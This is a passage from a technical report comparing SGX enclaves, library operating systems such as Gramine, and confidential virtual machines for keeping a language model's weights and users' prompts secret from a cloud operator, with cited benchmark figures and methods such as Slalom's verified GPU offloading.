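                      [out, size=m] uint8_t* reply, size_t m);
};
untrusted {
    int read_block(uint64_t number, [out, size=4096] uint8_t* block);
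};
```

The words `in` and `out` determine which way the generated code copies each buffer. The developer still has to check what the buffers contain, because the host can put anything in them.

*Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as difficult and labor-intensive, and *An Experimental Evaluation of TEE technology Evolution* (Coppolino, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2024) calls it complex and slow. The company could realistically build the key server this way, because the server is small and needs few calls. PyTorch is far larger, and the company would have to revisit its changes to PyTorch whenever it wanted a new release.

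Some tools automate part of the split. Glamdring and Panoply work from annotations that the programmer adds to the source code, but Liu and colleagues list both projects as inactive. *Automated Intel SGX Integration for Enhanced Application Security* describes a newer tool that takes annotated C or C++ code and makes the changes SGX requires, so the programmer doesn't need to know SGX. The tool would help a company whose secrets pass through a few functions, but almost every function in a model server handles the weights or the prompts, so little code could stay outside the enclave.

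### Moving the whole program with a library operating system

Library operating systems avoid the split by putting the whole program in the enclave. In *An Evaluation of Methods to Port Legacy Code to SGX Enclaves*, Shanker, Joseph and Ganapathy (2020) tried this and two other approaches on existing software, including OpenSSL, the Memcached database, a web server and a Python interpreter. One alternative wraps the C library's functions and runs the library outside the enclave. The other wraps the instructions that are forbidden inside the enclave. A library operating system handles many requests inside the enclave, so fewer kinds of request reach the host. With Graphene-SGX, the earlier name for Gramine on SGX, 38 kinds did. The drawback is that it is awkward for a developer to move part of the program out later, for speed or to trust less code.

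Gramine's *PyTorch PPML Framework Tutorial* ports a small PyTorch program that identifies the object in a photograph. The Python script doesn't change at all. The work goes into the manifest, which for the company's server might look like this:

```
libos.entrypoint = "/usr/bin/python3"
loader.argv = ["python3", "/app/serve.py"]

sgx.enclave_size = "32G"
sgx.max_threads = 64
sgx.remote_attestation = "dcap"

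fs.mounts = [
  { path = "/lib", uri = "file:/gramine/lib" },
  { path = "/usr", uri = "file:/usr" },
  { path = "/app", uri = "file:/app" },
  { type = "encrypted", path = "/weights", uri = "file:/weights", key_name = "model" },
]

sgx.trusted_files = [
  "file:/gramine/lib/",
  "file:/usr/",
  "file:/app/",
]

loader.env.SECRET_PROVISION_SERVERS = "keyserver:4433"
loader.env.SECRET_PROVISION_SET_KEY = "model"
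loader.env.SECRET_PROVISION_CONSTRUCTOR = "1"
loader.env.LD_PRELOAD = "libsecret_prov_attest.so"
```

This is a sketch. A real manifest would also list network settings and the key server's certificate.

The enclave has to hold the weights, PyTorch, Gramine and the model's working memory. Unless the processor and manifest allow memory to grow after start-up, Gramine reserves the full 32 GB at once, and the program can't use more. PyTorch normally starts about one thread per processor core, but the default limit is four threads, and Gramine may need three of them.

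Gramine's signing tool hashes every trusted file and adds the hashes to the manifest. If the operator later swaps a PyTorch library for another version, Gramine will not open the new file. Listing all of `/usr` as trusted is quick, but it also makes every other program in that directory trusted.

The company encrypts the weights before uploading them. When the enclave starts, a library supplied with Gramine attests to the key server and receives the key. Gramine then decrypts the weights as PyTorch reads them.

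Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues say in *Rapid Deployment of Confidential Cloud Applications with Gramine* that writing the manifest may be one of the hardest steps in adopting Gramine. The project has a tool that generates the manifest from a Docker image, the standard package for server software, since the image already contains most of the information needed.

### Where existing software gets stuck

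A correct manifest doesn't guarantee that the program will run. Gramine implements about 170 of Linux's roughly 360 system calls, many of them only in part, according to its feature list, which was last revised thoroughly in November 2023. Most of the missing calls are obscure, and PyTorch's basic functions work without them. But the PyTorch tutorial needed a development version of Gramine because a bug in the stable release at the time broke the example. *Confidential LLM Inference*, whose tests ran Llama 2 in Gramine, reports that partly implemented calls can also slow a program considerably, which makes them harder to spot than calls that fail.

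Starting another process is a bigger problem. On Linux, a new process at first shares most of its parent's memory, but Gramine gives it a separate enclave of the full size. In an example from Gramine's *Manifest syntax*, a shell runs one command to list files, and with a 4 GB enclave size the two processes take up 8 GB. A known bug can also corrupt Gramine's internal state if one thread starts a process while another is changing that state, and a PyTorch server has many threads. The company can block new processes in the manifest. Python often has a fallback when it can't start one, but some serving software does not.

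Dynamic loading works as long as the manifest covers every library. PyTorch's optional compiler, `torch.compile`, is harder to support because on a CPU it can generate C++ code, run an external compiler and load the result. In Gramine, the external compiler would need a second enclave, and the manifest could not already contain the new library's hash. The company would do better to compile the model in advance or turn the feature off.

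Occlum and SCONE make different compromises, which Kowalczyk and colleagues summarize:

| | Gramine | Occlum | SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the program | None | Recompile | Cross-compile |
| Linux system calls | About 170 of 360 | About 200 of 325 | Works at the level of the C library |
| Several processes | A separate enclave for each | All in one enclave | Advertised |
| Source code | Open | Open | Closed |

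Because Occlum's processes share an enclave, they can exchange data through a pipe about ten times as fast as Gramine's can. Liu and colleagues list Occlum among the tools that run existing programs without recompiling, so the table may reflect an older version of Occlum. SCONE links programs against a modified C library. According to *TEEMon* (2020), its enclave threads pass system calls to threads outside the enclave and collect the results later. Recompiling a PyTorch service would mean rebuilding the Python interpreter and every compiled package it uses, which most companies normally download ready-made.

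### Booting a confidential virtual machine

On a public cloud, the company selects a confidential machine type and a supported Linux image, boots it, installs PyTorch and starts the serving script. On its own server, it describes the virtual machine in a QEMU command or a configuration file that sets the memory, processor cores and boot files. Neither setup requires changes to PyTorch or the script. Child processes, shared memory and `torch.compile` work because the guest has a full Linux kernel.

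This also holds for more complicated software. *Confidential LLM Inference* ran DeepSpeed, which spreads a model over several processes, on ordinary Ubuntu in a TDX guest, and judged TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX. Coppolino and colleagues compared SGX, SEV and TDX using PyTorch, TensorFlow, two web servers and two data stores. They describe SEV as needing no changes to existing applications.

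### What "unmodified" leaves out

Suppose the company boots a standard Ubuntu image, copies the weights to its disk and starts the service. The processor encrypts the guest's memory, but the operator can read the weights from the disk. The operator could also have altered the image before it booted, and the company did not check it. PyTorch runs without changes to its code, but the company still has four jobs to do.

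Gramine encrypts the files marked in its manifest, while a TDX user has to set up disk encryption, such as LUKS, the Linux standard. Confidential Containers has a helper that mounts encrypted volumes, so its Kubernetes users don't have to change their container definitions.

Liu and colleagues note that the chain of trust in a CVM reaches only the initial operating system image, which makes it hard to verify the application. One way to let others check the application is to put PyTorch and the serving script on a read-only disk protected by dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block against a tree of hashes. The company puts the top hash of the tree in the kernel's boot settings. If the measurement covers those settings, it also covers every file on the disk. Engineers can't install a security fix on the running machine with this setup, so they have to build and test a new image instead.

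Zobaed and Salehi (2023), in *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning*, say a trusted application needs inspectable source code and a build that can be reproduced bit for bit. An ordinary installation script won't produce such a build, because it downloads whichever package versions are current that day. Wilde and colleagues found that few projects have reproducible builds. On a public cloud, the provider's closed firmware may prevent the company from calculating the full measurement.

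A small program in the guest's initial file system has to get an attestation report, send it to the key server and use the key it receives to unlock the weights. The key server has to check the measurement in the report as well as the signature, or the operator could boot a different image and get the key.

A standard cloud image is designed to let people in, and may include a remote login service, a console, a tool that accepts login keys from the host, and an agent that runs commands for the cloud provider. The company deploying the model has to remove all of these and disable memory dumps, or a root user could copy the weights. Its engineers then lose their usual way of investigating faults, so they need logs that help them diagnose problems without containing prompts.

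| Task | SGX with the SDK | SGX with Gramine | CVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the program running | Split it, rewrite the script, replace libraries | Write a manifest, work around missing features | Choose an image and boot it |
| Protect the weights on disk | Call the SDK's encrypted-file functions | Mark the files in the manifest | Set up disk encryption |
| Include the application in the measurement | Automatic for code in the enclave | List the files in the manifest | Build a read-only, measured image |
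| Deliver the key | Write the attestation code | Configure the supplied library | Add an attestation program to the boot process |
| Keep administrators out | No login service in the enclave | None unless the company adds one | Remove logins, consoles and agents |

### Software that runs but doesn't protect

A working Gramine port can easily lose its protection through its settings. The tutorial's starting example lets the host supply command-line arguments and environment variables, with a warning against doing this in production. With those settings, the operator could use the `LD_PRELOAD` variable to make Python load an extra library. Another setting lets the program open any file and only logs the ones missing from the manifest. This helps identify which files PyTorch needs, but if a company forgot to turn it off, its server would work normally without checking those files.

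Faults in the porting tools can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues built a program that tests such tools by making requests from inside the protected environment and sending bad replies from the host. They tried it on Gramine, Occlum, Mystikos (another library operating system) and Confidential Containers, and found twelve new bugs and problems that received three CVE numbers.

Several of the bugs came from gaps in compatibility. In Occlum, a program could gain write access to a file it had mapped as read-only, because Occlum reported success where Linux would have returned an error. Gramine keeps semaphores, which processes use to take turns, in shared memory outside the enclave. A program that relies on them will run, but the host can change them and interfere with the program's timing.

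Confidential Containers did better on files and communication between processes, where its real Linux kernel showed no abnormal behavior. But it had a flaw in a driver for a virtual device, and earlier research had also shown that a malicious container could read the memory of another container in the same CVM. The study tested three enclave tools and only one based on CVMs, so its totals are not enough to rank the two designs. The results do show that a successful test run isn't evidence of security with either design.

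### Do library operating systems close the gap?

Having to rewrite software for enclaves was arguably a problem of SGX's early years. Kowalczyk and colleagues, who develop Gramine, date its first production release to late 2021 and know of at least six companies building products on it. IBM uses it in a system that tracks prescriptions for the whole German population. Gramine also includes file encryption, hash checks and key delivery, which a CVM owner has to assemble. For a server that runs as one process on a fixed version of PyTorch, porting it securely to Gramine might take no more work than setting up a secure CVM. A CVM saves the most work for a company that boots a standard image and does no further setup, but that company also gets the least protection.

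The reply is less convincing for distributed inference, in which several processes or machines share one model. Serving software often starts a worker for each part of the model and passes data between workers through shared memory. If each enclave's size is fixed at 32 GB at start-up, a launcher and four workers would reserve 160 GB in Gramine, even though each worker would hold only a quarter of the weights. Adding memory on demand avoids this waste, but shared memory is still outside the enclaves, so the workers would have to encrypt what they put there or use Gramine's encrypted pipes. Gramine also ignores or lacks the system calls that place memory close to a particular processor, which matter on a server with several processors.

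A CVM keeps all the workers on one machine inside the same boundary, so they can share memory as usual. If the model spans several machines, the company still has to encrypt the traffic between them and have each guest check the others' attestation. The company's 7-billion-parameter model fits in one process, so the company can put off these problems until it needs a larger model.

With both designs, each new version of PyTorch changes the measurement, so the company has to build, test and approve the enclave or CVM image again. A CVM also needs a new image for each fix to the guest kernel, whereas an enclave's measurement doesn't change when the operator patches the host's kernel. But a new PyTorch release may use a system call or a way of starting processes that Gramine doesn't support. Gramine's developers add calls as real programs need them, and until then the company has to stay on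 the old version or write the missing code itself. The same release will probably run in a CVM on the day it appears, because PyTorch's developers test on Linux.

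## Running neural networks inside SGX enclaves

The first processors with SGX reserved 128 MB of memory for enclaves. The memory encryption engine used part of this for its own records, which left about 90 MB for code and data. Most neural networks were already too big for that. VGG-16, an image-recognition network that researchers often use in tests, has 138.4 million weights of 4 bytes each:

$$138.4 \times 10^6 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 554 \text{ MB}$$

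This is about six times the usable memory. The language-model company's weights take up 14 GB at 2 bytes each, which is about 156 times the usable memory.

An enclave could exceed the limit by paging to ordinary memory, but the processor had to encrypt each page on the way out and decrypt and check it on the way back. Paging works well for a program that keeps returning to the same few pages, but less well for a neural network, which goes through its layers in order. By the time it returns to the first layer, the later ones have pushed that layer's pages out.

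Measurements in *Privado* allow a rough estimate of how long paging would take. AlexNet, an older image network whose weights fill about 60,000 pages, caused about 65,000 page faults per image in an enclave, so it was loading nearly the whole network each time. The time per image rose from 0.99 to 1.88 seconds, an increase of about 14 microseconds per fault. A language model reads nearly all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates. At 14 microseconds for each of its 3.4 million pages, the company's model would spend about 47 seconds on paging per token.

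### Fitting the network into 90 MB

One response was to use smaller software. *TensorSCONE* (Kunkel, Le Quoc and colleagues, 2019) ran Google's TensorFlow library in an enclave using SCONE, which also encrypts files and network traffic. For inference (running a trained network on new inputs), it used TensorFlow Lite, a reduced version for phones. *secureTF* (2021) also builds on SCONE.

TensorFlow Lite still needed about 330 MB to classify an image with a network called Inception-v4. It processed 0.85 images a second inside the enclave, compared with 2.69 when running normally. Some of the difference came from SCONE's C library. In simulation mode, without hardware protection, the system processed 2.31 images a second, so hardware protection reduced its speed by 63%. Kunkel and colleagues suspect that paging caused this slowdown. They note that in an earlier test the Memcached database, whose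 64 MB cache fits in protected memory, ran faster under SCONE than normally. Encrypting files added about 2% to the running time.

Privado takes a trained network in a standard file format and generates enclave code for that network alone. Its tests on a single processor core show how much depends on whether the network fits:

| Network | Enclave memory | Normal time per image | Page faults per image | Change in time with Privado |
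|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 48 MB | 0.49 s | 0 | −27% |
| VGG-19, for small images | 90 MB | 0.62 s | 0 | −1% |
| Wide ResNet | 249 MB | 12.3 s | About 62,000 | +16% |
| AlexNet | 258 MB | 0.99 s | About 65,000 | +90% |
| ResNet-50 | 332 MB | 4.51 s | About 83,000 | +38% |
| DenseNet | 547 MB | 3.08 s | About 137,000 | +83% |

*Privado* reports an average overhead of 17% over 11 networks, but this average is misleading. The six networks that didn't fit in the enclave's protected memory ran 46% slower on average than they did outside an enclave. The five that fitted ran 18% faster, because Intel's development kit has more efficient versions of some standard functions, such as memory allocation.

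Wide ResNet and AlexNet used similar amounts of memory and caused similar numbers of faults. But Wide ResNet does far more computation with each weight, so paging accounted for less of its running time. A language model that generates one token at a time is more like AlexNet, because it uses most weights for only one multiplication per token.

Processing several inputs together normally makes better use of each weight, but every extra input also needs working memory, so batching could slow a network down in an early enclave. SqueezeNet ran faster than normal with one image, but a batch of three pushed its memory use past 90 MB and made it slower than normal.

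*Occlumency* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger slowdown. Eight image networks ran 6.4 times slower with Caffe, another machine-learning library, inside an enclave than outside it. The difference from Privado may be partly because Privado's baseline was slow. Its normal version of ResNet-50 took 4.51 seconds per image, and paging adds proportionally less to a slow program than to a fast one.

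Occlumency avoids most of the paging by keeping the weights in ordinary memory. The enclave copies in the weights for the current layer, checks their hash to detect tampering, and reuses the space for the next layer. It also breaks up convolutions, the main operation in image networks, so they need less working memory, and it copies, checks and computes in parallel. These changes made inference 3.6 times as fast as the plain enclave version, but still 72% slower than running without an enclave.

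The hash shows that nobody has changed the weights, but the operator can read them. Lee and colleagues accept this because they aim to protect only users' data and many developers use public models. The language-model company could encrypt its weights and decrypt each layer inside the enclave, but it would again have to decrypt 14 GB for every pass through the model.

### Letting an untrusted GPU do the multiplication

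Even an enclave with enough memory has to compute on the CPU. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found that an unprotected GPU processed 900 images a second with MobileNet, a small image network, while their enclave processed 16. They designed Slalom to use the GPU without trusting it.

Nearly all the computation in a neural network happens in linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights. Between these layers, the network applies simple nonlinear functions, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In VGG-16, these functions account for about 1.5% of the computation on one CPU thread. Slalom runs the nonlinear functions in the enclave and sends the linear layers to the GPU. The operator controls the GPU, so the enclave must check the GPU's results, and the check must be faster than repeating the multiplication.

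It uses a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the GPU returns a matrix $C$ and the enclave wants to know whether $C = AB$. The enclave picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

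and suppose the GPU returns 51 instead of 50 in the last position. With $r = (2, 3)$, the enclave computes $Br = (28, 38)$ and then $A(Br) = (104, 236)$. But $Cr = (104, 239)$, so the enclave rejects the result. The error would have gone unnoticed only if the second number in $r$ had been 0.

Because the test never multiplies two matrices together, it needs only $3n^2$ multiplications for $n \times n$ matrices, compared with $n^3$ for the standard way of computing $AB$. When $n$ is 2,048, that is about 12.6 million multiplications instead of 8.6 billion.

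### Why a wrong answer almost never passes

A correct $C$ always passes. If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = C - AB$ has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call it $d_{ij}$. The test passes only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including entry $i$:

$$d_{ij}\, r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}\, r_k = 0$$

Whatever the other numbers in $r$ are, just one value of $r_j$ satisfies this equation:

$$r_j = -\frac{1}{d_{ij}} \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}\, r_k$$

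If the enclave picks each number in $r$ from a set of $|S|$ possible values, it hits that value with probability at most $1/|S|$. Repeating the test $t$ times with fresh random vectors reduces the probability to $1/|S|^t$. For a network with $L$ linear layers, the chance that the GPU gets any wrong answer past the enclave is therefore at most

$$\frac{L}{|S|^t}$$

Slalom uses about $2^{20}$ possible values and runs the test twice per layer. For 50 layers, the GPU's chance of success is less than 1 in 22 billion.

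Slalom's check requires exact arithmetic, since rounding errors would make it reject correct results. Slalom therefore converts the weights and inputs to integers and calculates modulo a prime just below $2^{24}$. In the networks that Tramèr and Boneh tested, this reduced accuracy by no more than about 0.5%.

The measured speedup was smaller than the reduction in multiplications. For square matrices with up to 2,048 rows, checking a product inside the enclave was four to eight times as fast as computing it. Memory speed is a likely reason, because the check does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, while a full matrix multiplication can reuse numbers many times.

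Slalom saves more by doing part of the check in advance. Let a layer multiply an input $x$ by fixed weights $W$ to give $y = xW$. The enclave picks $r$, computes $Wr$ once and keeps both secret. For each later input, it only has to test whether

$$y\,r = x\,(Wr)$$

The enclave no longer needs the weights themselves, so the memory for VGG-16 falls from 550 MB to 36 MB. The vector $r$ must stay secret from the operator, who could otherwise add an error $e$ to $y$ for which $e\,r = 0$ and still pass the test.

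### Hiding the inputs but not the weights

The test detects wrong answers, but the GPU still needs an input to multiply. Slalom hides the input by adding a random mask. Before any user sends data, the enclave picks a mask $m$ and computes $u = mW$. When an input $x$ arrives, the enclave sends $x + m$ to the GPU, which returns

$$(x + m)W = xW + mW = xW + u$$

The enclave subtracts $u$ to get the answer. Because the arithmetic wraps around at the prime and every mask is equally likely, $x + m$ looks like random numbers whatever $x$ is. Each mask is safe to use only once, because if the enclave used the same mask for $x$ and $x'$, the operator could subtract the two messages and learn $x - x'$.

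Computing $mW$ takes as much work as computing $xW$, so the masks only move the multiplication to an earlier time. This suits a service with quiet periods, but a server that is busy all day would have no spare time to compute $mW$ in advance. The stored values take up about 54 MB for each VGG-16 image, and the enclave can encrypt them and leave them on the host.

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor with an Nvidia Titan XP GPU. VGG-16 ran 20.3 times as fast as it did entirely inside the enclave when Slalom only checked the GPU's results, and 10.7 times as fast when Slalom also hid the inputs. A modified MobileNet, which does less computation per layer than VGG-16, ran 4.1 times as fast with both protections. The GPU was busy at most 10% of the time, so a faster one would have helped little.

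None of this protects the weights. The GPU has to hold $W$ in readable form to multiply by it, and the mask covers only $x$. Suppose the enclave also masked the weights with a random matrix $M$. The GPU would return

$$(x + m)(W + M) = xW + xM + mW + mM$$

The enclave could compute $mW$ and $mM$ in advance, but not $xM$, which depends on the user's input. Computing $xM$ once the input arrives would take as much work as the original layer.

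Slalom therefore suits a public model, or one that belongs to the server's operator. It could hide prompts from the language-model company's operator, but would give that operator all 14 GB of weights. The enclave also couldn't prepare masks in advance for a language model's attention layers, though it could still check their products. These layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones, multiply two matrices that both depend on the prompt.

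### Hiding which memory the network uses

Memory accesses can leak information from many kinds of machine-learning program. In an early attempt to prevent this, *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016), Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues rewrote five machine-learning algorithms by hand so that their memory accesses would not depend on private data. According to *Privado*, SGX and encryption slowed these programs by between 0.01% and 91%, and hiding the memory accesses added about 0.3% for a neural network that recognized handwritten digits.

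Researchers disagreed about whether neural networks needed such protection. Tramèr and Boneh considered these leaks a minor concern, because a standard network performs the same operations on every input. Lee and colleagues made a similar argument for Occlumency. This is true of the mathematics, but not of all the software. Torch, for example, replaced negative numbers with zero using code like this:

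```
if (x <= 0)
    x = 0;
```

The program writes to memory only when the number is zero or negative, so the operating system can use page faults to infer which branch the program took. In *Privado*'s attack, the attacker runs known images through the network, records the memory accesses and trains a simple classifier on them. The classifier then identified encrypted handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and small color photographs with 71%. The networks themselves, which processed the images directly, scored 99% and 79%.

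The attack distinguished between only ten classes of image, and the attacker needed a copy of the network to practice on. Still, it is good evidence that an enclave running ordinary machine-learning code can leak information about the data it is processing.

Privado automatically finds branches that depend on the input and replaces them with conditional moves, instructions that choose between two values inside the processor. The program then reads and writes the same addresses whichever value is chosen. This added only about 1% to the running time on average, because these networks have few such branches and all those examined had the same simple form.

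### Training inside an enclave

Training a neural network needs more memory than inference because the program has to keep intermediate results to calculate how to adjust the weights. Kunkel and colleagues trained a small image network in an SGX enclave. With one thread, training took three times as long as in simulation mode. With four threads, it took six times as long because each additional thread slowed the enclave version down. They concluded that adding machines was the only way to train faster.

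Slalom's methods don't transfer easily to training. The weights change after every batch of examples, so the enclave would have to recompute $Wr$ and $mW$ each time, which removes the benefit of computing them in advance. The weights also vary more in size, which makes them harder to convert to whole numbers. Slalom exposes the weights to the GPU, and the owner of a new private model may need to hide them. Tramèr and Boneh suggested using very large batches to reduce the checking work per example, but left training as an open problem.

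Later systems tried to solve different parts of this problem, while others focused on training between parties that don't trust one another:

- **Chiron** (2018) runs a service provider's training code on a customer's data inside enclaves. A sandbox prevents the code from leaking the data, and the customer doesn't see the code.
- **Citadel** (2021) gives each data owner a separate training enclave. The enclaves mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out when another enclave adds the updates together, so the model's owner sees only the total.
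- **DarKnight** (2021) mixes several inputs with random noise and sends a different mixture to each GPU. The enclave solves a set of linear equations to recover the separate answers. Because the GPUs process the noise along with the inputs, the enclave doesn't have to compute $mW$ in advance.
- **Goten** (2021) divides both inputs and weights into random shares and gives them to GPUs on different servers, so no single server can read the weights.

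The security of DarKnight and Goten depends on nobody combining the data sent to different GPUs or servers. The language-model company rents everything from one operator, who could collect all of that data. To use Goten safely, the company would need several independent providers, and the GPUs would have to exchange data over the slower connections between those providers.

### When the limit rose to hundreds of gigabytes

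In 2019, Lee and colleagues thought the 128 MB limit on enclave memory might rise to 256 MB, but considered a large increase unlikely. They reasoned that SGX was meant for small trusted functions, and that other programs couldn't use memory reserved for enclaves. In 2021, Intel dropped the integrity tree and allowed up to 512 GB of enclave memory per processor on third-generation Xeon servers.

Microsoft's *Public preview* (2021) announced Azure virtual machines with these processors and reported a 1,500-fold increase in the enclave page cache. It listed machine-learning training and inference among the uses. The 512 GB limit is about 36 times the size of the language-model company's weights, so the enclave can load them once and keep them in memory.

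This made some of the earlier designs unnecessary, but not all of them:

| Technique | Problem it addressed | Still useful with a large EPC? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-sized libraries and small batches | The program overflowed 90 MB | No, for most models |
| Loading weights layer by layer | Paging slowed the network | No, unless the model exceeds the new limit |
| Keeping only $Wr$ in the enclave | The weights didn't fit | Not to save memory, but it still makes checking faster |
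| Sending linear layers to a GPU | The CPU was slow | Yes, if the weights aren't secret |
| Making memory accesses independent of the input | The operating system could observe them | Yes |
| Splitting work among separate GPU owners | Training needed GPUs but couldn't trust them | Yes, if the owners are independent |

Avoiding SGX's memory limit accounts for only part of Slalom's speed. Tramèr and Boneh repeated their tests on the same processor outside an enclave, where the limit didn't apply. Even with checking and masking, using the GPU made VGG-16 run 8.1 times as fast as on one CPU core. The larger EPC should help more with multithreading. Early enclaves gained little or nothing from extra threads, which Tramèr and Boneh attributed to the additional memory each thread needed.

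Recent work on SGX can therefore use simpler designs. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* ran all of Llama 2 and its PyTorch software in an enclave, with overheads of about 5% for the 7-billion-parameter version on a single processor. The enclave protected the prompts, weights and intermediate results without masks or an outside GPU. The test used the largest EPC the server allowed, and the paper lists paging as a source of overhead with a smaller EPC. The server's processors also had AMX, built-in circuits for matrix multiplication that the early SGX desktop chips lacked.

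Some of the older tools have since moved to CVMs. One is SCONE, which Schambach and colleagues used in EnclaveX.

### What an enclave can hold now

The company also needs memory for its users' conversations. A language model keeps intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If the company's model has the same layout as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it stores two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, this comes to

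$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.52 \text{ MB per token}$$

A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes about 2.1 GB. Sixty-four such conversations need 137 GB, or 151 GB with the weights, well within the 512 GB limit. An early enclave would have run out of space after about 170 tokens, even without any weights. The 32 GB enclave in the earlier Gramine example can hold at most eight full conversations, so the company would need to set a larger size.

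Programs use memory less efficiently when an enclave spans two processors. Outside an enclave, a program can normally look up which memory is closest to each processor and keep data near the cores that use it. SGX presents all the memory as a single block, so a program's data may all end up in memory attached to one processor. In the 2025 tests, this and the encryption between processors raised SGX's overhead to as much as 230%. The company can avoid the problem by running a separate copy of its model on each processor, which takes another 14 GB of memory. This wouldn't work for a model too large for one processor's memory.

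SGX still can't extend an enclave's protection to a GPU. A company can keep its model's weights secret by computing on the CPU, or it can use a GPU with Slalom's approach, which reveals the weights to the GPU's owner. A CPU may be fast enough to run a 7-billion-parameter model for a few users, but relying on one is a serious limitation for larger models and for training.

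## Speed and cost measured side by side

A current server can hold the language-model company's 14 GB of weights in either an enclave or a CVM, so the company can compare the two on speed and price. Protection slows a program down in up to three ways. Memory encryption adds a small delay to each memory access. Crossing the boundary, for example when an enclave exits or a guest calls the hypervisor, takes longer than the same step on an ordinary machine. A CVM also pays the normal cost of a virtual machine, mainly because the processor has to translate each address twice. If a job takes time $T_0$ on an unprotected physical server, its protected time is roughly

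$$T = T_0\,(1 + v)(1 + m) + N c$$

where $v$ is the slowdown from virtualization, $m$ is the slowdown from memory encryption, $N$ is the number of crossings and $c$ is the extra time for each one. For an enclave on a physical server, $v$ is zero.

### Llama 2 in an enclave and in a virtual machine

*Confidential LLM Inference*, by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), tested a workload very close to the company's service. They ran the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on servers with two fifth-generation Xeon processors each. The main tests used prompts of 1,024 tokens and outputs of 128. They compared an unprotected physical server ("bare metal"), an SGX enclave with Gramine, a plain virtual machine and a TDX guest.

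On a single processor, they measured these overheads:

| Set-up | Compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain virtual machine | Bare metal | 1.82–5.38% |
| SGX with Gramine | Bare metal | 4.80–6.15% |
| TDX | Bare metal | 5.51–10.68% |
| TDX | Plain virtual machine | 3.02–7.01% |

SGX was usually a little faster than TDX, mostly because virtualization slowed TDX. The security features added about the same overhead in both. In every set-up, the next token arrived well within the roughly 200 milliseconds a person takes to read a word.

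The choice of software affected speed much more than the choice of protection. Before the main tests, Chrapek and colleagues compared several ways of running the 7-billion-parameter model on bare metal. Intel's extension for PyTorch was the fastest. The popular serving library vLLM was 50% slower, and Hugging Face's library was 100% slower.

Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%, so the results aren't specific to Llama 2. However, Intel provided the hardware and some of the funding, and there is little independent confirmation. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) also reports overheads below 10% for Llama 2 in SGX and TDX, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same study.

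### Why larger batches cost less to protect

Chrapek and colleagues timed each step of the model in a TDX guest. The steps that lost the most time move a lot of data, which suggests that memory encryption is a major cause. The overhead should therefore shrink when the model does more arithmetic on each byte it reads.

Serving several users at once has this effect. Suppose a model has $P$ parameters of 2 bytes each and generates one token for each of $b$ conversations. It reads the $2P$ bytes of weights once and does about $2Pb$ operations, a multiplication and an addition per weight for each conversation. Leaving aside the stored results of earlier tokens, the number of operations per byte is

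$$\frac{2Pb}{2P} = b$$

With 8-bit weights, TDX's throughput overhead fell from 9–11% in small batches to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. With 16-bit weights, it was 2% at a batch size of 64. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the stored results for earlier tokens grew so large that memory became the bottleneck again.

Intel's matrix instructions, AMX, sped up the model by only 1–4% in small batches of 16-bit work but by hundreds of percent in large ones. They also reduced TDX's overhead, by up to 30% for latency and 2% for throughput. This is slightly surprising, because faster arithmetic should make slow memory more noticeable. Chrapek and colleagues explain that AMX reduced traffic between the two processors they used to measure latency. Turning AMX off raised the throughput overhead especially for 8-bit weights, to as much as 96%, because Intel's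 software had no good alternative for that format.

### Why a second processor costs so much

When the model ran across both processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12.11–23.81%. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors, and its tokens took longer than the 200-millisecond target.

Two of the causes, encryption between the processors and poor memory placement, also raised SGX's overhead to as much as 230%. The TDX driver ignored the memory placement the researchers requested. Even on a single processor, a setting that divides the chip into separate memory regions increased the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so the researchers turned it off.

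Page size also contributed to the overhead. The processor keeps recent address translations in a small cache, and larger pages let each entry cover more memory. The company's weights fill about 14 pages of 1 GB but about 7,000 pages of 2 MB. TDX used 2 MB pages even when the researchers had reserved 1 GB ones. In a plain virtual machine, the smaller pages added 3.19–5.20% overhead.

These are mostly limits of the drivers, so newer software could remove them. The encryption between processors would remain.

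### Ordinary applications in 2024

Neural networks do a lot of arithmetic and make few requests to the outside. Other programs make far more. Coppolino and colleagues compared Gramine, Occlum and TDX with unprotected runs on one pre-release Intel server, using four processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Program | TDX | SGX with Gramine | SGX with Occlum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Slower than Gramine on all four tests | Often close to unprotected speed | About level with TDX |
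| TensorFlow | Close to unprotected speed, sometimes faster | Slightly slower | Up to 6 times as long |
| Redis database | Highest throughput | Low throughput | Slower than Gramine |
| NGINX web server | 28.6% overhead | 67.6% overhead | Slower than Gramine |
| Node.js web server | Handled the full load of up to 8,000 requests | Stalled above 500 requests | Stalled above 500 requests |

In the PyTorch test, as in the Llama 2 tests, an enclave with Gramine was slightly faster than a TDX guest. The web server tests show how much crossings slow an enclave, which has to leave protected memory for network traffic. TDX sometimes outperformed the unprotected runs, which suggests that small differences in these tests don't mean much.

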